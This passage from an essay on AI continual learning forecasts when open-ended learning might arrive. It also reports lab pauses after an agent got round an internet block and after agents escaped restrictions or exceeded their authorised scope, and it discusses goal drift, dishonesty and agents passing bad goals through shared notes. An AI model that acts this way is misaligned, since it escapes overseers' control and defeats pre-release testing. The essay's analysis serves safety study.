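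| Selection by internal judgement | Sutskever's reliable generalisation and Greenblatt's robust self-checking come closest | A sense of what is plausible that improves without outside marking |
| Open-ended accumulation | Lasting updates, as in Patel's learning on the job or Karpathy's sleep phase | Updates that build on each other for years and remove false beliefs |

Grounded rewards and lasting updates together would give an agent everything except internal judgement. Byrnes thinks this could be enough in principle, since evolution works without judgement, but only where the agent can go through an extraordinary amount of trial and error. In the 2025 paper, Silver and Sutton mentioned a more optimistic argument, that even one grounded signal could produce broad intelligence because reaching a simple goal in a complicated world often takes many skills. Judgement might be one of those skills,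 in which case the table would have one fewer gap.

Patel's forecast could come true without a sharp left turn. The AI video editor in his example learns from its employer's reactions, so a person still does much of the selecting, and it needs to learn one channel's style rather than invent new fields. A company could sell excellent learners of this kind for years.

Byrnes is sceptical that language models can accumulate enough learning. By open-ended learning he means something like what humanity did between 30,000 BC and today, inventing new fields and then further fields on top of them. That is very far from the sales assistant's notes. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes him as saying that open-ended learning is impossible for language models. Even if it were possible, he would expect it to require constant changes to the weights, because he doesn't believe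 a model could hold centuries of new knowledge in its context.

Fields with reliable checks are likely to reach this transition first, because a system can use evidence to select results where other fields would have to rely on judgement. Mathematics has proof checkers, and a programmer can write tests that show whether a program works. The system still has to accumulate what it learns, but every correct proof gives it a dependable result to build on. AlphaProof had already made some progress towards this transition.

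Developers hope that skills learned on checkable problems will spread to other problems. Byrnes thought this had happened to some extent with reasoning models, because training them on questions with known answers also improved their performance on new scientific problems, though he had heard that they became slightly worse at poetry. This suggests that a system could learn open-endedly in mathematics well before it could in law or business, and that the transition might reach different fields at different times.

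The danger of an early crossing would depend on the field. A system that only proves theorems has few ways to act on what it discovers, while a programming agent has many more, because what it discovers is about computers, perhaps including the ones that run its tests. Good behaviour by the theorem prover would therefore be weak evidence that the programming agent would behave well.

### Changes of goal that need no sharp left turn

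An agent with much weaker learning could still change its goals after release, as Subramani and colleagues warn in their post on safety and alignment, partly because its developer would no longer choose what it learns. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and an agent might pick up similar habits from its job. An agent might also replace several conflicting values with one simpler principle, as some people move from ordinary morality to utilitarianism, the view that only total welfare matters. Current models already reflect on such conflicts, but without a memory they lose their conclusions when the session ends. Agents that share notes or weight updates could also pass a bad goal to each other. These changes are more dangerous if learning can take the agent arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested, and if people can't read what it has learned.

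Such changes would also make pre-release tests less informative. In her 2025 keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan counted training on feedback among the methods that assume an unchanging model. Subramani and colleagues add that a developer could hardly recreate months of an agent's memories to test it in advance. They also see benefits, since people could monitor memories that agents write in plain language, and a developer could quickly retrain an agent that misbehaved in a new situation. But they are unsure whether a method that lets an agent keep learning new skills would work as well for correcting its values.

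## When might that transition occur, and how suddenly?

A forecast of "continual learning" by a certain year could refer to any of three events. A widely used product could start to keep lasting changes from its use. An AI could learn a job as quickly and as well as a good new employee. Or an AI could begin Byrnes's open-ended autonomous learning and keep making discoveries without people's help. Only the third is the dangerous transition. Most dates people gave in 2025 are for the first two, so they are at best evidence about something the transition may depend on.

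| Event | What it would look like for the sales assistant | Forecasts that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting updates in a widely used product | It keeps the manager's corrections for good | Patel's first versions in 2026; Douglas's 2026 |
| Humanlike learning on the job | After six months it is as good as a colleague who started the same day | Patel's 2032; Kokotajlo's 2028; part of Karpathy's decade; Sutskever's 5 to 20 years |
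| Open-ended autonomous learning | Alone with the sales records, it works out why customers leave, uses that to find a better way to set prices, and keeps going for years | Hardly any from 2025; forecasts of automated AI research bear on it indirectly |

Sutskever came closest to forecasting the transition, because the learner he describes becomes superhuman by learning. The events could also happen in a different order from the table. A lab could let a model learn continuously internally, where it trusts the users, well before it was willing to sell one.

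### Lasting updates in a widely used product

By a loose standard, the transition has already happened. Zvi Mowshowitz predicted in February 2026 that stored procedures and context would solve continual learning well enough, and that this would be clear within the year. The memory features that labs now sell fit his description, though researchers have measured only modest gains from such features.

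If the transition requires a model's weights to change, it has happened only in small parts of the market. Cursor's retraining is one example, and Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, is another. Trajectory's customers connect an open model to the software they use and collect data on how well it performs, and Trajectory's platform then retrains the model automatically. Inc. Russia reports that the company raised $45 million at a valuation of $300 million, and that Harvey and Rogo use the platform to teach models the finer points of analysing contracts and valuing businesses. The founders acknowledge that their approach resembles AI that improves itself, but say it is much safer because people stay in control of the training.

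While writing their 2026 sequence, Subramani and colleagues ran a small survey of AI safety researchers, nine of whom let them publish the answers. Of the seven who answered a question about timing, five gave less than a 50% chance that continually learning agents would be widespread within three years, including three who gave less than 30%. The answers to each forecasting question spread over 70 percentage points. One respondent, who had said 40%, would have said 65% for working prototypes that weren't widely used because of cost, reliability or security. Another expected it to take 10 to 15 years.

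Subramani and colleagues call the survey low-effort, and seven people are too few to give a useful average. Still, the jump from 40% to 65% suggests that the obstacles to a product are partly commercial. Commercial obstacles would matter much less to a lab using such a system on its own research.

Longer contexts could also bring the transition closer without any change to the weights. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that context lengths are growing 30-fold a year and predicts large effects soon even if growth continues at a fraction of that pace. Advertised lengths do not seem to have kept growing that fast, though. An earlier Gemini model accepted about two million tokens, and essays from 2026 still assume roughly one million.

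### General intelligence, with and without learning

The best-known forecasts outside the 2025 debate concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define with little reference to learning. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when most of them would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as an AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, assuming it does, put it at 2050. The median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of predicting other events, put it at 2047.

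If Patel is right about why people are useful at work, an AI could hardly meet that definition without learning on the job. The panel's date would then be roughly the latest date for humanlike learning to arrive. But the panel answered in April and May, and the institute has written that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. So 2050 deserves less weight than its precision and the panel's size might imply.

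In late July 2026, users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The weaker system must pass a conversation test, a test of resolving ambiguous sentences and a school mathematics exam, and it must learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. Only the game tests learning from experience, and the system need not keep learning afterward. The stronger system must pass a longer and tougher conversation test, do well on exams in many subjects and on programming problems, and control a robot that assembles a model car. A clever system with frozen weights and a good robot could meet all these requirements. Patel's forecast is also for 2032, but it is about something different.

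The survey's respondents were divided on whether general ability needs this kind of learning. They were considering "transformative" AI, which can do by itself the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. Four of the six who answered thought the first such systems would more likely than not learn continually. The other two did not, so in their view the economy could change enormously before this kind of learning arrived.

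### Whether the method already exists

In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, published in early 2026, Samuel Knoche argues that learning in the weights may be closer than most people assume. He writes that language models already have two memories better than any person's, the weights and the context, but no path from one to the other. An overhang is an ability that known techniques could already produce but that nobody has yet used them to build. Knoche suspects that Google researchers have published such techniques.

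Knoche's main examples are Titans and Hope, the experimental design behind Nested Learning. Titans adds a memory module that changes its own weights as the model reads, and changes them more when the text is surprising. Training the whole model beforehand teaches the module what to store and what to forget. In the Nested Learning experiment that he finds most striking, a model had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With in-context learning alone, it lost the first language when it moved on to the second. With three levels of updating memory, it did nearly as well on the first language as if it had never seen the second.

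The models tested were tiny by commercial standards. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and the largest Hope model 1.3 billion, whereas commercial models are probably hundreds of times bigger. The Manchu experiment used a modified version of an existing model with 8 billion weights.

Serving such a model would also be expensive, which is more of an obstacle to a product than to a research system. Companies make chatbots cheaper to run by processing many users' requests together through a single set of weights, and they would lose most of that saving if every user's weights were different. Knoche therefore expects the first uses to be updates that a developer computes once and shares among many users, or custom models for firms that would otherwise pay $200,000 for a senior engineer.

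One commenter thinks the main shortage is data. The long texts that developers train on are mostly books, PDFs and snippets joined together, and hardly any of them show somebody failing, getting feedback and learning from it. He suggests that a design like Titans might already be capable of crude continual learning, and that nobody would know because nobody has trained it on the right examples. Another commenter, who had assumed the data would come from use after release, agreed that examples for teaching a model how to learn in the first place are scarce.

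If the commenter is right, large labs could probably overcome the obstacle by spending enough money, and progress might then look sudden from outside. Knoche notes that the length of task models could complete doubled about every seven months until reasoning models arrived in late 2024, and every four or five months after that. He thinks learning in the weights could bring a similar change of pace, because models working on long tasks now rely on repeated summaries that lose a lot of information.

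Most of a year has passed since Knoche wrote, and no large lab appears to have released a general model of this kind. This is mild evidence against an overhang, or at least one that is easy to exploit. Even if Hope worked perfectly at full size, it would mainly supply lasting updates and perhaps humanlike learning on the job. Those abilities, such as remembering Manchu after learning Kalamang, are far from the ability to invent a new field of knowledge.

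### Forecasts of automated AI research

Other forecasts are about AI systems that do AI research and could find whatever method is missing. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a target it repeated in *Research acceleration* in September 2026. Sam Altman has said that the company may miss it. A target is weaker evidence than a forecast, since a company might choose it partly to motivate its staff and investors.

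The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes the most detailed forecasts, which changed considerably during 2026. Its first milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading lab would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

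In August the group added a simple way to calculate the date. It starts from the coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the labs' own programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them, suggested a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which moves the date to November 2027.

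The AI Futures Project also judged in August that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace described in *AI 2027*. One of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, gave only a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

Three months later, after METR reported on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Roughly, this means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it and dismiss all its human researchers than keep a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

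METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about 1.9 times its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, Lifland and colleagues took AI to be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the model of Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, gave less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. Several rough extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and the group's full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gave February 2027.

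Many of these methods start from the same few facts about one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and the company then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. One sceptic wrote that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is among the most alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3.

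METR also measured pace by scores on well-specified tests, where AI systems can most easily check their own work. An AI could greatly speed up that kind of progress while its judgement improved much less in fields without such tests. A faster pace also does not show that a model learns from experience, since people using frozen models could produce it by retraining more often.

Other forecasters' reactions varied. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if there were no slowdown and nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks that some people are overreacting and that others should have changed their forecasts months earlier, when the labs were already describing how fast they were moving. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of the OpenAI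 Foundation in September, gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, according to a Japanese article reposted by HeadTopics. He reportedly based this partly on the newest models having produced hundreds of results in mathematics in about a month.

The labs' statements support the same view but commit the labs to little. A personal newsletter, therandomarchivist's *2027*, reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, expected AI that improves AI to speed up the company's work further over the next twelve months. It also reports that OpenAI rated its Astra 6.2 model "High" for AI self-improvement in November. The newsletter is a weak source, and such a rating describes what a model might contribute to research, not how it learns.

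A forecast of a superhuman AI researcher bears more directly on the transition than a forecast of an automated coder. If a company could dismiss all its researchers and keep making discoveries, its AI systems would together resemble Byrnes's mathematicians in their locked building, at least in AI research. The systems might do this through notes and frequent retraining, without any single model learning as it worked. Byrnes doubts that language models can get that far, so he would probably dispute the forecast more than the inference drawn from it.

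### Two routes to the transition

People could find the method, either by scaling up something like Hope or by inventing something new. Or AI systems could take over AI research and find it themselves, as Kokotajlo expects. The probabilities in this example are illustrative and don't come from any forecaster.

Suppose people have a 30% chance of finding the method by the end of 2030. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that AI automates AI research before then, and that, if it does, the automated researchers have a 40% chance of finding the method in time. The automated route then has a 50% × 40% = 20% chance of success. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44%.

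The two routes are probably not independent. If the method is a small change to existing training, both people and machines are likely to find it, and if it needs an idea nobody is close to, both may well fail. Suppose the method is equally likely to be easy or hard to find. If it is easy, people have a 55% chance of finding it and automated research has a 35% chance. If it is hard, each has a 5% chance. Their average chances are still 30% and 20%, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 40%. In the extreme case, where automated research succeeds only when people would have succeeded anyway, it falls to 30%.

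The table keeps the 30% for people and treats the routes as independent.

| Chance that AI automates AI research by 2030 | Chance that it then finds the method | Chance for the automated route | Chance that either route succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 44% |
| 80% | 40% | 32% | 52% |
| 80% | 10% | 8% | 36% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 75% |

Someone who fully accepted the AI Futures Project's November forecast might raise the 50% in the first column to 80% or more, but with the second column unchanged, this adds only eight points to the total. The second column matters more, and METR's report barely covers it. Patel and Byrnes would put a low number there because they doubt that a system without this kind of learning could discover it, while Kokotajlo would put a high one. Christiano's mathematics results are some evidence for Kokotajlo's view, since they show that current models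 can find things people had not found, but a proof is much easier to check than a new learning algorithm.

### Copies that pool what they learn

Patel has given opposite answers about what would happen once AI learns on the job. In his June 2025 essay, he argued that copies of one AI could work in every kind of job and combine what they learn, which people cannot do. A single AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. He thought it might quickly become a superintelligence without further progress in algorithms, and called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

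By December he expected much less explosive gains. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that the first thousand copies doing a consultant's job would each learn a lot and the next thousand less, and he doubted that the millionth copy would see anything important that the rest had missed. He also expected the lab with the first crude version to reveal roughly how it worked just by selling it, so rivals would soon catch up. This second argument is about which company gets ahead, and the whole industry could still improve very fast with every lab close behind the leader.

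A made-up case shows how both of his views could be right. Suppose the sales assistant's job involves 10,000 separate lessons, all equally common, and each copy learns 100 of them in a month. One copy then knows 1% of the job. A hundred copies that pool their lessons know about 63%, and a thousand know more than 99.9%. The pool would learn in a month what takes one copy years, but ten thousand copies would know barely more than a thousand would.

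Real jobs also have rare lessons, which keep arriving after the common ones have been learned. A commenter on the December essay argued that in AI research even the billionth copy of an AI would see something important that the others had not. He also thought that automating all of a researcher's job is worth far more than automating 90% to 99% of it, so a small final improvement in learning could have a very large effect.

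Open-ended learning would change the example more fundamentally, because each discovery would create new lessons. A thousand sales assistants who pool what they notice will eventually learn all they can about the job, but a thousand researchers who build on each other's results could keep learning indefinitely. Patel's reasons for expecting a gradual change apply well to learning existing jobs and much less well to the transition Byrnes describes.

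### How much computing a human-level learner would need

Ryan Greenblatt, replying to the June essay, estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime, and that AI developers would soon use 10²⁷, about 3,300 times as many, in a single training run. If a system learned as efficiently as the best people and used no more computing for each lesson than a brain does, existing computers would be enough to make it vastly superhuman almost at once.

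Greenblatt did not expect this, since he thought AI would automate its own research before it learned so efficiently. He also warned that efficient learning might need a lot of computing, in which case an AI that learned on the job might not become superintelligent so quickly. Still, his argument suggests that if developers are compensating for inefficient learning with thousands of lifetimes' worth of computing, a method that closed even part of the gap could suddenly make AI much more capable.

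Reasonable estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of ten or more. But even a tenth of 3,300 would be too large to support a forecast of slow progress.

### A couple of years, or a single training run

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes imagines somebody starting a training run from scratch with a better learning algorithm and watching its ability rise without levelling off, as AlphaGo's playing strength did. But he bets that the change will be "more gradual than literally a single run". He thinks it might take a couple of years, though he expects people to waste that time.

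He wrote this in January 2025. He said his argument was not meant to show that language models would still lack the full set of abilities a year later, and that OpenAI's unreleased models might already be starting to develop them. His "couple of years" is how long the transition would take once it started, and he did not say when it would start.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts imply a faster transition. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives during 2027 and the chance of automating all white-collar work before 2028 is about one half, the gap between the two is probably months. In August, however, the group had changed its model to predict a slower transition. The model now accounted for the fact that a discovery about training helps only after someone has trained a model with it, which makes a very fast change less likely. Halstead thought the model might leave out other delays, so in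 a quarter of his simulations he set a minimum of six months between an automated coder and automated white-collar work. He also set a maximum in many simulations, because he expected AI to speed up the production of computer hardware as well.

How much warning people get is partly a separate question. Patel expected plenty, because labs release new features quickly and the first versions of continual learning would be visibly broken. That holds for products, but it would not help outsiders if the decisive system were running inside a lab. Fields where results can be checked reliably are also likely to make the transition first, so mathematics might give some warning before law or business changed. Hundreds of new mathematical results in a month could be the start of that warning, or could show only that a strong model can now solve many problems people had already posed.

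### Experiments as a brake

Silver and Sutton hoped that the slow pace of physical experience would limit how fast AI improves itself. For example, suppose experiments take 20% of a research project's time and cannot go any faster, and AI does the other 80% a hundred times faster than people. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.008), or a little under 5. Doing the other 80% a thousand times faster would barely increase that.

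Byrnes replies that better judgement reduces the number of experiments needed. He compares outside evidence to the fuel of research and judgement to its engine and steering wheel. If better judgement halved the experiments in the example, so that they took 10% of the old total, the speed-up would rise from about 5 to about 9. Experiments would still limit the speed of research, but they would slow a good researcher less than a bad one. Quintin Pope had allowed for a related danger, an AI that gathers and analyses biological data in a very fast cycle, but the speed of that cycle also depends on how quickly cells grow.

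Experiments slow AI research less than they slow drug development, because a training run can take minutes or weeks, while a drug trial takes years. Researchers can also test many questions about learning on small models first. But training runs still take time and use a limited supply of computing power, so AI research would not speed up without limit.

The slowness of physical work would still matter for safety. Cotra expects that AI systems produced by such a feedback loop could develop new weapons very quickly. If those weapons need laboratory work, there may be a delay between an AI becoming much better than people at research and being able to use that research to overpower them. Attacks on computer systems and plans that rely on persuading people need no laboratory, so slow physical work would not protect against them.

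### Pauses and reasons to hold such systems back

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their own work several times in 2026. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of the reinforcement learning it uses to prepare its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September, after an agent got round a block on internet access during training, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model that did not reliably stay within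 its authorised scope.

OpenAI and Anthropic did this because their agents had been breaking into computer systems or escaping their restrictions, not because they were worried about learning after release. Still, much of what they stopped was experiential learning, in which models practise actions and learn from the results, so a similar industry-wide rule would slow the transition directly.

The actual delay seems to have been short. Anthropic released a new model on 9 November, and OpenAI had published safety documents for Astra 6.2 by the middle of that month. In September, Dario Amodei called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and Sam Altman agreed. Donald Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Christiano now wants the labs to stop part of their work on making models more capable until it is safe. He fears that competition with China and research leaks would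 keep them from stopping even after they noticed the danger.

Labs also have a reason to hold back systems that keep learning, because safety training would no longer be the last training the model receives (*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*). One survey respondent thought labs had not released such systems for this reason, since they cannot know what users will write and so cannot control what the model becomes. Other obstacles, such as cost, could explain the delay just as well.

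Commercial pressure favors an earlier transition. Another respondent expected continual learning to speed up AI adoption so much that AI companies would become more profitable and a pause would become politically harder. A third suspected that labs might already be closer to continual learning than outsiders think, because their internal agents share so much through common code and instruction files. The safety reasons for delay apply mainly to public release, so they might postpone lasting updates in products but not the transition inside labs.

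Many of the forecasts leave out deliberate delay. Since August the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technology allows. A prediction about the actual world has to be lower to allow for deliberate delay. If the 44% in the example assumes full speed, and there is a one-in-four chance of a long pause that would halve that probability, the result is about 39%. Delays of weeks, like those of 2026, would hardly change the forecast.

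### What would move the estimate

The most direct evidence would come from leaving a group of agents without new human material for several months, like the mathematicians in Byrnes's example. If they learned as much in the sixth month as in the first, and later discoveries depended on earlier ones, the estimated date should move much earlier. It should move most if the agents improved in a field without a reliable checker. Gains that shrank towards zero would suggest a later date, as would finding in a longer version of the 2026 memory tests that agents with notes got faster but no better.

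If a lab showed that a design like Hope worked in a full-sized commercial model through thousands of updates without damaging old skills, the chance that people find the method should rise sharply. Repeated failures at that size would be evidence against Knoche's overhang, especially if the labs had trained the models on examples of learning from feedback.

METR's estimate will be easier to judge after a second measurement. If METR found a similar acceleration at other labs and published the underlying data, or if the factor of 1.7 rose to 2.5 by the summer of 2027, forecasts for 2027 and 2028 would look much stronger. If the factor stayed at 1.7, AI might have taken over the easier parts of research but stalled on the rest. Mowshowitz notes that small differences in how fast progress accelerates change the dates a lot, so one measurement cannot settle much.

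Useful evidence about the timing would be whether a product called "continual learning" still improves in its sixth month with one customer, and whether it has started to find things that nobody at that company knew. The release of such a product should not change the estimate by itself.
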